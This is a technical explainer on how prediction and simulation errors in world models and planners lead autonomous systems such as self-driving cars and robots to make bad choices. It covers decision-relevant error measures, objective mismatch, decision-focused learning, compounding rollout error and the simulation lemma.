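# Outcome Prediction and Simulation Fidelity as Sources of Error in Autonomous Decisions

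## How a machine chooses by predicting consequences

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car or warehouse robot, that selects its own actions without a person approving each one. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, like stopping whenever an object comes within a metre. Many others predict what would probably follow from each available action, then take the action with the best predicted result. Prediction lets a machine handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule and reject a bad action without first trying it, but a wrong prediction can produce a wrong choice.

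A predictive model takes a situation and a possible action and returns a predicted result. A simulator is a predictive model that runs forward step by step, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. One run is called a rollout. Engineers write some simulators by hand and train others on data. Trained simulators are usually called world models, but the term is used loosely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six research objects that now share the label. The planner is the part of the system that compares predicted results and picks an action. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

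### The decision loop

An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van about 14 metres ahead and stops in the lane. At that speed, the car will cover the distance in one second. It can brake or swerve into the next lane.

The loop starts with an estimate of the current state, which includes the car's speed and position, where the pedestrian is standing and how slippery the road is. Cameras and laser sensors return noisy measurements, and the car has to infer friction. Next the planner lists candidate actions, perhaps full braking, a hard swerve and mixtures of the two. The predictive model then estimates the outcome of each.

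When a car brakes in a straight line, tyres with friction coefficient μ can slow it by at most μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a car at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) metres to stop. Dividing by v shows that braking avoids the collision only if the time to collision is at least v/(2μg). At 50 km/h, this is 0.71 seconds on a dry road (μ = 1.0) and 1.09 seconds on a wet one (μ = 0.65). If the time to collision is one second, the car stops about four metres short of the pedestrian on the dry road but hits her at roughly 14 km/h on the wet one. The formula ignores any delay before the brakes take effect, so a real car would need more time.

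In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) found the same boundary when they simulated a car approaching a junction blocked by a truck. Their results also show why the list of candidates matters, since a planner cannot choose to swerve if swerving is not on its list, however good its predictions are. Strategies that included steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases, against 45% for braking alone.

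The planner then gives each predicted result a score. Where several results are possible, it usually multiplies the score of each by its probability and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* explains that considering only the most likely outcome is not enough, because some unlikely outcomes are disastrous. Suppose braking on the wet road means hitting the pedestrian at 14 km/h, which scores −100. Swerving scores 0 if the next lane is empty and −1,000 if the car hits an oncoming one. If the lane has a 95% chance of being empty, swerving has an expected score of −50, which is better than braking. If the chance is only 85%, the expected score of swerving falls to −150, and braking is better.

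The car then acts, observes what happened and starts again. Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Dodging the Moose*, ran such a loop on a real electric car faced with a suddenly appearing obstacle. Every 0.2 seconds, the planner searched for the sequence of accelerations with the lowest total penalty, which combined closeness to the obstacle, sideways sliding, departure from the desired speed and steering effort. The car carried out only the first step of the plan before the planner solved the problem again, a method called model predictive control. Planners of this type normally start each search from their previous plan. When an obstacle appears suddenly, that plan is a poor starting point, and the search may not find an acceptable plan in time. Gharavi and colleagues therefore added a backup that imitates a driver steering away as fast as possible. A planner can therefore choose badly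 because it ran out of time, even if its predictions were accurate.

Repeating the loop also lets the planner correct for prediction errors. If the car brakes gently and slows less than predicted, the planner can detect the shortfall at the next observation and brake harder. It has much less opportunity to correct a swerve across a lane.

### Three jobs for a simulator

So far, the simulator has only predicted the results of the planner's possible actions while the car is choosing among them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use from two others, and the same error does different damage in each.

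When a planner runs a simulator while making a decision, a simulation error immediately affects that one choice. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the simulator predicts that the car can brake in time on a wet road, so the car brakes and hits a pedestrian. New observations can still correct the car's next choice.

Developers can instead use a simulator to train a policy, which practises braking and swerving in a very large number of simulated emergencies. The finished car may carry only the policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this approach with explicit search at decision time. Because the simulated tyres grip too well, the policy learns to brake too late. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can retain such biases after it stops querying the simulator. A car that carries only the policy makes no explicit forecast to compare with what happened, so the fault is harder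 to trace.

The remaining use of a simulator is testing. Developers run a finished policy through simulated emergencies and count the crashes. The simulator doesn't control a real car here, so its errors mislead people instead. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, a company may release a car that brakes too late. If the simulator is too harsh, the company may reject a sound car, which costs money and may also reduce safety if that car was better than what it would have replaced. Robotics researchers have begun to use learned simulators for such tests. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes WorldEval, a system that ranks robot policies, including successive versions of one policy, entirely inside a world model.

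Wang and colleagues add that a simulated test is weak evidence unless the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. That condition is hard to meet when one simulator does several jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator that both trains and tests the company's driving software. The software, the simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving all build on the same underlying AI model. Waymo presents this sharing as a strength, and it does let an improvement in one part benefit the others. But a blind spot in the shared model could affect both the driving software and its tests. Finding out whether it does requires validation, which means checking the simulator against reality.

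### What the predictions are made of

Predictive models draw on different sources of knowledge. Gharavi and colleagues built theirs from physics, using Newton's laws for a simplified vehicle with one front and one rear wheel and a standard formula for tyre forces. Such a model has relatively few parameters, such as mass and friction, and an engineer can inspect each one. To reduce computing time, the planner used a simpler version that tracks only position and velocity.

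Learned dynamics replace the equations with a function, usually a neural network, fitted to records of what the system did and what happened next. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method, in which the network predicts the next state from a recorded state and action, and is then adjusted to reduce the difference between its prediction and the recorded next state. This works where nobody knows the equations, but the resulting model is harder to inspect.

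Predicting what the pedestrian will do requires a different method, because no law of motion determines whether she will freeze, retreat or run. The crudest method assumes she will keep her current speed and heading. Better methods use models trained on recordings of how people move.

Some recent world models generate the sensor data itself. In February, Waymo (2026) announced its Waymo World Model and showed its driving software evading a vehicle going the wrong way. The scene starts from a real event and continues in generated camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance by laser). Language models can also contribute predictions from general knowledge, such as that a ball rolling into the road may mean a child is behind it. In August, Waymo (2026) reported that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Its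 cars use them for high-level hints and use faster components for split-second control.

### How predictions go wrong

Any of these models can start from the wrong state. If the car has lost track of the pedestrian behind the van, its model will predict an empty lane even if the physics is flawless. A model can also have the right equations but a wrong parameter, as when it assumes dry-road friction of 1.0 on a road where the true figure is 0.65. A wrong structure is a more fundamental error. If a model moves the pedestrian in a straight line whatever the car does, no choice of parameters will make it account for people jumping out of the way.

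Randomness limits how well even a perfect model can predict. If half of all pedestrians in this position step back and half run on, the best possible forecast is fifty-fifty. A model that returns a single answer cannot represent that forecast. The common training method of minimising squared error also pulls the answer towards the average, so the model predicts that the pedestrian will stay where she is, which no pedestrian in this example does. Luo and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to train the model to return a range of outcomes with their probabilities.

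Uncertainty from chance, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, remains however much data anyone collects. Uncertainty from ignorance, called epistemic, shrinks with more or better information. The friction of this stretch of road, for example, has a definite value that the car lacks but a sensor could measure. Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. Whether the pedestrian retreats is pure chance to a model that receives only her position, but partly predictable to one that also detects which way she is looking.

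A planner can handle chance well by running a thousand rollouts, letting the simulated pedestrian behave differently in each, and averaging the results. But if every rollout uses the same wrong value for friction, averaging doesn't remove the error, even though the average looks precise. To represent its ignorance of the true friction, the planner would have to vary that value across rollouts as well.

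Distribution shift is the use of a model in situations, or with actions, unlike those it was built or trained on. An obvious example is a car trained on summer roads and then driven in snow. A shift in actions is easier to miss. Recordings of ordinary driving contain a lot of gentle braking but hardly any full-lock steering at 50 km/h, so a vehicle model learned from them is least reliable for swerves, which the planner needs to predict in an emergency.

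Luo and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Take a policy's value to be the total reward it can expect to collect. The gap between its value in the learned model and its value in reality obeys

|V(model) − V(real)| ≤ A√ε_m + B√ε_π

Here ε_m caps the model's average error on the recorded data, and ε_π caps how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected those data. A and B depend on the size of the rewards and how far ahead the system looks. Even if the model fits its data perfectly (ε_m = 0), the second term remains. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an unfamiliar policy won't necessarily go wrong, but a low error on the recorded data can't rule out that it will.

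### Robots that simulated a rescue

An early experiment shows the whole loop. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself, its surroundings and its neighbours. The robot had to cross an arena containing a "hole", represented by a marked square 60 cm on a side. A second robot, standing in for a human, could not sense the hole and drove straight at it.

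Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified case of four actions, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision, human kept out |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

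If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the human, in this case the collision. The working version compared about 30 possible destinations. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate ten seconds for each destination. An overhead motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so the robot avoided most of the difficulty of estimating the current state.

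When alone, the robot avoided the hole every time. With another robot acting as a proxy human, it averted the danger in every run, even though its simulator had a known structural error in assuming that the other robot would move in a perfectly straight line. Updating the positions every half second kept this error small, and the error shrank further as the two robots got closer.

Then the experimenters added a second proxy human, also heading for the hole. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was time to save at least one. Videos of the failures showed what Winfield calls dithering. The robot set off towards one proxy human, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed to save either. The arrangement was nearly symmetrical, and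 the paper attributes the successes to small chance differences in starting position and timing that made the robot favour one side early enough. The team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should write it.

One explanation for those 14 failures is that the forecast for each option held only if the robot stuck to that option, and nothing in the loop made it do so. Sensor error and bad physics had little to do with them. Each cycle started with no memory of the last, which limited the straight-line error when there was one human to save but let the robot change course fatally when there were two. Prediction gets harder still when other agents are planning too. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* recounts a later test in which two robots, each with its own internal simulator, approached each other and sometimes got stuck sidestepping, as two strangers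 do on a pavement.

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) tested the consequence engine in a corridor with five other moving robots and measured how often any of them came within 22 cm. Looking further ahead did not always help, because almost every path eventually meets some danger, and a robot that rejects them all stands still. Over 54 real runs of each robot, a purely reactive robot spent 25.2% of the time too close to another, compared with 2.0% for a robot with a look-ahead of 7.5 to 15 seconds, which took about 60% longer to cross. In simulation, the figures were 22.3% and 0.3%. The difference between simulation and reality was within the range of chance for the reactive robot, but not for the robot that chose its actions by simulating them, which looked about six times safer in simulation than it turned out to be.

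## Which prediction errors change the choice

A planner uses predictions only to compare actions, so a prediction error does harm only if it changes which action the planner chooses. Regret measures that harm as the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one.

Suppose a model estimates the value of every option to within e, meaning that no estimate is more than e too high or too low. Write V for true values and V̂ for estimates, a* for the best option and â for the one the planner picks. The planner picked â because V̂(â) is at least as large as V̂(a*), so

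V(a*) − V(â) ≤ [V̂(a*) + e] − [V̂(â) − e] ≤ 2e

Regret therefore cannot exceed 2e. It equals 2e when the predicted value of the best option is too low by e and that of the chosen option is too high by e. If the best option's true value exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2e, the planner always picks it.

The bound is only an upper limit on regret, and an error of any size causes no regret if it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the wet-road example, suppose the true chance that the next lane is clear is 85%. Swerving then carries a 15% risk of a collision scored at −1,000, so its expected score is −150, compared with −100 for braking, and the car should brake.

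| Model's mistake | Braking | Swerving | Largest error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −150 | 0 | Brake | 0 |
| Predicts ten times too much harm from any collision | −1,000 | −1,500 | 1,350 | Brake | 0 |
| Puts the chance of a clear lane at 50% | −100 | −500 | 350 | Brake | 0 |
| Puts the chance of a clear lane at 91% | −100 | −90 | 60 | Swerve | 50 |

The car swerves instead of braking when the estimated chance that the other lane is clear exceeds 90%. Of the three faulty models, only the one with the smallest error causes harm, because its estimate is six percentage points too high and crosses that threshold. With an estimate 35 points too low, the car still brakes, as it would with an accurate one.

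Developers rarely know e, which concerns the values of options. They usually measure the difference between predicted and recorded states, averaged over everything in the state. The simulation lemma can turn a limit on the error at each step into a limit on e, but the average doesn't show which errors would change a choice.

### Moving the error while holding its total fixed

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how misleading that average can be. Their test world is an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the far side. A perfect plan takes 11 to 13 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are irrelevant: a colour that stays fixed for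 the whole episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two stray objects, one that drifts and one that jumps to a random place each time.

To control where the errors fell, the experimenters made 48 models that computed the correct next state and then added random noise, at one level for the relevant numbers and another for the scenery. By raising one level and lowering the other, they got pairs of models with almost the same total error, divided very differently between the two. They also used seven neural networks trained on recorded moves, for a total of 55 models. The same type of planner used each model to play.

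For each model, the team compared total error with what they call decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), averaged over many test rollouts:

DRPE = average of (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

H is the number of simulated steps (ten in their tests), sₜⱼ is the true value of number j at step t, and ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value. The weights wⱼ add up to one and are zero for the scenery. Total error uses the same formula, with equal weights on all twelve numbers.

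Across the 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with lower error always succeeded more often. Two models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the first succeeded 97% of the time and the second 37%. All the noise added to the first was in the scenery. Some noise in the relevant numbers was also harmless, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Noise of a tenth of a cell per step left success at 97%, while noise of about a third of a cell reduced it to 37%.

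The experiment's design guarantees part of this result, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers and noise in the others could not have affected it. The figure of −0.25 depends on how much irrelevant noise the experimenters chose to inject, so it does not estimate how total error performs in general. But the matched pair shows that total error can fail completely at ranking two models, even in a world this simple.

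Which predicted numbers are irrelevant to the choice depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour against one with noise on the flipping bit. In the original task, both succeeded 97% of the time. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was active, and stepping on the other one ended the episode with a penalty. The model with the noisy colour fell to 82% in this task while the other stayed at 97%, although the noisy-colour model had slightly lower total error. The paper describes this as a reversal of rankings, but strictly it was a change from a tie to a 15-point gap.

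The trained networks also exposed a weakness in DRPE, which averages error over the relevant quantities and so can miss an error at a single decisive event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average error on the "carrying" number was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. At the moment of pickup, however, it predicted a carrying value of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. No rollout through the door therefore appeared to succeed, and the agent never reached the goal. Another network, trained only on the six relevant numbers, had the lowest DRPE of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. The most successful network, at 79%, was trained with extra weight on key pickups and door openings.

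DRPE also requires someone to know which numbers are relevant. Rough knowledge was enough here, since equal weights on the six relevant numbers worked as well as carefully graded ones. But estimating relevance from data, by learning a value function and checking which numbers affected it, put about 40% of the weight on scenery, and the resulting score was no better than total error. Wrongly including just the colour among the relevant numbers weakened the correlation among the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

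### Training for accuracy, acting for reward

Researchers had described the underlying problem years earlier. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the name objective mismatch: developers fit a model to maximise one quantity and then use it to maximise another. In training, they choose the model's parameters θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

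which is high when the model gives high probability to the next states s′ that actually followed each recorded state s and action a. In use, the planner chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards, Σ r(s, a). The reward r appears nowhere in the training formula.

Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running figure. Higher likelihood was somewhat associated with higher reward on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states. They then took a cart model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that such a model can't be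 detected from its likelihood, the usual score, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because they searched for it deliberately.

Limited model capacity makes the mismatch worse, because training uses that capacity where it most reduces the average error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images, where getting the background right lowers the squared error more than getting a small moving object right, because the background has more pixels. In the car's case, the building behind the pedestrian may fill more of the image than she does. A similar problem arises when researchers score forecasts of other road users' movements by their average distance from the recorded path.

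One remedy is to define what a model has to get right in terms of its use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that many planners repeat, the Bellman update. Given a function v that assigns a worth to each state, the update for a policy π is

T_π v(s) = expected value of [r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where A is the action the policy takes in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies Π and a chosen set of functions 𝒱, if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. If no function in 𝒱 depends on the colour of the parked van, a model that scrambles the colour is equivalent to a perfect one. The matching loss adds up the disagreements between the true update and the model's update T̃:

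loss = Σ_π Σ_v ‖T_π v − T̃_π v‖

Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting a model by likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained on the new loss led to better policies than models trained by likelihood, especially when the models had limited capacity. They also argue that the principle helps explain MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose learned model predicts quantities useful for planning, such as rewards and values, without having to reproduce the board.

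Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, went further and trained the predictor on regret itself. In their setting, a program predicts a list of costs, such as travel times on every road, and a solver then finds the cheapest decision. If c is the true list, ĉ the predicted one, w(ĉ) the decision that looks cheapest under the prediction and z(c) the lowest cost truly achievable, the loss is

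loss = c·w(ĉ) − z(c)

Their smallest example has two roads between the same two points. The travel time on each road is a curved function of one observed quantity, x, but the predictor can only fit straight lines. Ordinary least squares produces two lines close to the data, but they cross in the wrong place, so for a range of x the traveller takes the slower road. Training on the decision loss produces two lines that fit the data badly but cross where the curves do, so the traveller chooses correctly in every training case.

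The loss is hard to minimise because it stays flat while the decision stays the same and jumps when the decision changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimise a smoother function that is never below it. On a grid of 40 road segments, their method and least squares performed about equally when the true relationship was close to linear, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. Their method did better than least squares as the relationship became more curved and the straight-line predictor fitted it less well. Accuracy and good decisions conflict most when the model cannot represent the true relationship.

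This approach, now called decision-focused learning, also affects which data are worth collecting. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, points out that collecting data wherever predictions are most uncertain does not suit this approach. For example, if no sensible route uses a road, there is no need to collect more data on its travel time, even if the prediction is very uncertain.

### Errors that every candidate shares

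Recent work on visual world models applies the same reasoning to planners that choose actions based on images. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. The planner predicts the latent state that each candidate action sequence would lead to, then picks the sequence whose predicted state is closest to the latent state of a goal image.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the prediction error into an average shared by all candidates and a remainder specific to each. For K candidates with errors r₁ to r_K, shared part r̄ and remainders δ_k, the squared error divides exactly:

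(1/K) Σ ‖r_k‖² = ‖r̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖δ_k‖²

The shared error was larger than the candidate-specific error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the candidate-specific errors improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting only the shared error was not clearly better in any of the 16 combinations.

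Shared error can still change the choice. Shifting every predicted outcome by r̄ has the same effect as moving the goal by −r̄. A small shift of a distant goal seldom changes which candidate is nearest, but a large one can. In a separate test with another model, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks.

In November, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, turned this into a bound. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, cannot change which is lowest. They therefore remove as much error as possible in this way and call what is left the decision-relevant residual (DRR). With predicted costs ĉ_k and true costs c_k,

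DRR = the smallest achievable value of max_k |a ĉ_k + b − c_k|, over all a > 0 and all b

and regret is at most twice the DRR. This is the 2e bound with the harmless rescaling taken out first, and it can be much tighter. In the brake-or-swerve table, the DRR is zero for both harmless models. For the harmful one it is 25, and twice 25 is exactly the 50 points lost.

To test whether the DRR matters in practice, Lu and colleagues fixed 128 candidate plans at each starting point and ran every one in a simulator, so that all models chose from the same options with known outcomes. They gave six published models extra training by three methods, making 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but choices improved by very uneven amounts. Two configurations, for example, each cut squared error by 23% on the development data. In the first, on PushT, where the task is to push a block into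 position, the DRR fell by 19%, and on fresh test data the training closed 57% of the gap between the starting model's choices and choices made with the true outcomes. In the second, on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the DRR fell by only 3% and the training closed 8% of the gap, too little to distinguish from no improvement.

Across all 18 configurations, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in DRR and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. The difference is suggestive, but 18 configurations built from six models are a small sample. The team's preregistered measure, how often a model orders two candidates correctly, reached 0.73.

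Reducing the harmful part of the error is harder than measuring it. Min and colleagues tested six training objectives in 72 runs. Some lowered the candidate-specific error, but in closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions determined what happened next, they could not confirm any gain in success over ordinary training with the same budget. Lu and colleagues combined the scores of three separately trained copies of a model. This partly cancels errors peculiar to one copy, which matters most when candidates are nearly tied, because a planner then tends to pick whichever one its model overrates (the optimizer's curse). On PushT, combining scores raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while letting a single copy search three times as many candidates did not help. Across nine preregistered comparisons, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

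### When the next decision is different

Whether a prediction error is harmless depends on the options and the goal, so a model fitted to one decision may fail at the next. Suppose the car has a third option, mounting the kerb, which would hit nobody but wreck a wheel, and every model correctly scores it at −200. Braking, at −100, is still best. But the model that predicts ten times too much harm from collisions scores braking at −1,000, so the car mounts the kerb. The outcome is 100 points worse because of an error that did no harm when there were only two options.

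This objection has a precise form in the theory of value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues showed that adding a policy or value function to the list can only rule models out, and that a rich enough list rules out every model except the true one. A model that has to serve every possible decision must therefore be accurate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related practical point that objective mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, but fixing it becomes critical when the environment changes.

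The usual reply is to train for both aims at once. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, did this for digital twins, which are simulators of a particular real system, such as a patient. They illustrate the need with two simulators of a person with diabetes. The one whose glucose curves lie closer to the truth ranks the best insulin plan last, because its small errors carry the curve out of the healthy range. Their training loss is

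(1 − λ) × simulation error + λ × ranking error

where ranking error measures how badly the simulator orders pairs of policies, and λ sets the balance. Across a set of control tasks, this cut regret by more than half while raising squared prediction error by 17%. It also ranked policies better when those policies had played no part in training, so the benefit was not confined to the decisions used to fit the model.

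That answers the objection for new options but not for new goals, since the reward function stayed the same throughout. The rankings treated as correct were also estimated from recorded data, so mistakes in them could pass into the simulator. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) develops methods that keep retraining the predictor as the data and the objective change, and proves limits on the resulting regret. It demonstrates them on a knapsack problem, choosing which items to pack, which is very different from driving a car or treating a patient.

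Another option is to keep the training the same and change how the model is tested. Wang, Fan and Huang recommend publishing a model's error separately for each part of the state, along with its error on decisive events. A developer with a new task can then reweight those figures without retraining the model, if someone knows what the task depends on.

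## How errors grow when predictions are chained

In a 50-step rollout, the model makes its first prediction from an observation and the other 49 from its own previous output, including its mistakes. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) identifies two errors. The model is imperfect, and from the second step on its input is also inaccurate. That input can be a state that never occurs in reality, such as a car halfway through a wall, which no training data could have prepared the model for. Researchers call the combined effect compounding error.

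### How fast an error can grow

How errors grow depends on what the real system does to small differences. Suppose two copies of a system start slightly apart and receive the same action. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between them. L is below 1 for two marbles sinking through a bowl of syrup, because they drift together, and above 1 for two brooms balanced on end at slightly different angles, because they fall further and further apart.

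Suppose the model's one-step error never exceeds e, and write E_k for the error after k steps. Then

E_{k+1} ≤ e + L × E_k

because the new prediction adds up to e, while the system multiplies the existing error by up to L. Starting from zero error and repeating this H times gives e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)), which adds up to

E_H ≤ e (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply H × e when L is exactly 1. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out this proof. With a one-step error of 1 cm and L = 1.1, the limit after 50 steps is about 11.6 metres. With L = 1 it is 50 cm, and with L = 0.9 it stays under 10 cm however long the rollout. The one-step accuracy is the same in all three cases.

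These are worst cases, in which every error pushes in the same direction. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the typical total at L = 1 would be about 7 cm after 50 steps. A wrong friction value biases every step the same way, so the errors it causes don't cancel.

Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, studied how the choice of system, the data and the training of the model affect long-range error. Using both simulated and real-world data, they found that the system's own dynamics mattered most, so a rollout length that works for one machine is a poor guide to another. Contact with objects is especially hard to predict. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists sharp discontinuities among the reasons why long rollouts are brittle in contact-heavy tasks. For example,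 a gripper that closes two millimetres to one side of a handle may miss the cup altogether. No moderate value of L describes such an abrupt change in outcome, so the formula gives no useful limit.

The proof also implicitly requires the one-step error to stay below e at the states the model predicts, including impossible ones. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses a variant that takes L from the learned model instead of the real system, so the one-step error has to be small only at states that really occur. This suggests training a smoother model, one with a smaller L. But Luo and colleagues point out that if the real system has a large L, such a model may be unable to fit it, which would raise the one-step error.

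### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, first proved the simulation lemma, which turns a limit on one-step error into a limit on the error in value. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form, for a model that already knows the rewards:

|J*(π) − J(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × average of ‖P(·|s, a) − P*(·|s, a)‖₁

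Here J*(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in reality, and J(π) is its expected total reward in the model. Both totals discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. V_max is the largest possible total, equal to the largest single reward times the effective horizon.

P*(·|s, a) lists the true probabilities of every next state after action a in state s, and P(·|s, a) lists the model's. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists, giving 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if no next state is possible under both. The average covers the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in reality, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

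The derivation of the lemma considers a run that follows reality for t steps and the model from then on. Its expected total is J(π) when t = 0 and approaches J*(π) as t grows. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single model transition with a real one and changes nothing else. This changes the expected total by at most γ^(t+1) × V_max × the one-step error, because misplaced probability can at worst replace a future worth V_max with one worth nothing. Adding up these bounds over all t gives γ V_max/(1 − γ) times the average error, and rounding the γ in the numerator up to 1 gives the formula.

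If γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is 100 steps and V_max is 100. A one-step error of 0.001 then allows a value error of up to 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 points out of 100. A one-step error of 0.01 allows up to 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative because no two values can differ by more than that.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out how much of this pessimism is necessary. They start from the original lemma, in which ε is the largest one-step error at any state and the limit is γε/(2(1 − γ)²) for rewards up to 1. The limit is divided by 2 because the double bars count misplaced probability twice, where it is missing and where it turns up. The original proof adds another ε/2 of misplaced probability at every step. With ε = 0.01, the total reaches 150% after 300 steps, although at most 100% of the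 probability can be misplaced.

Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after 300 steps at least 22% remains. Their limit, again with known rewards, is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| One-step error | Jiang's form | Original form | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
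| 0.01 | 100 (empty) | 49.5 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 (empty) | 495 (empty) | 83 |

The new limit never exceeds V_max, but for small errors it is hardly lower than the original. It is also the best possible limit, because the value error equals it exactly in an example from Lobel and Parr. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts that the system leaves it with probability ε/2 per step for a state that gives no reward. Any stronger guarantee has to use more information about the task. Because regret can be twice the value error, a planner with a one-step error of 0.01 could lose up to 66 points out of 100.

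### Why practice looks worse than theory

Luo and colleagues describe the growth in the lemma as quadratic in the horizon, while Jiang describes it as linear, because they measure the error differently. V_max already contains one factor of the horizon, so the error grows quadratically in points but linearly as a share of the maximum. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers tasks with a single final score between 0 and 1, where the two measures are the same. In these tasks, simulation error contributes at most H times the one-step error, and never more than 1.

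Theory does not match experience here. According to Jiang, linear error growth is the best that methods learning from single transitions can generally achieve. When used for planning, popular model-free methods, which learn the values of actions without predicting the next state, often have guarantees that allow quadratic growth, yet learned models are the ones notorious for compounding error.

Jiang's explanation is that developers usually minimise the wrong one-step error. The lemma requires the predicted probabilities to be nearly right. Training by maximum likelihood can achieve this, given enough data and a model class that contains the true model. Many deep-learning systems instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. Suppose such a model places a car one millimetre from where it ends up. The squared error is tiny, but the model has given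 zero probability to the state that occurred, so the error in the lemma is 2, the maximum. Jiang cites experiments in which models trained on raw pixels produced configurations that the real system could never reach, and the models' errors then accumulated badly.

This also explains why the stretching factor L is missing from the lemma. If the probabilities are wrong by 0.001 at each step, at least 97% of the probability still matches after 50 steps, even for a falling broom. By contrast, a model that is always off by a millimetre leaves the true path at the first step, and the system can stretch that gap from then on.

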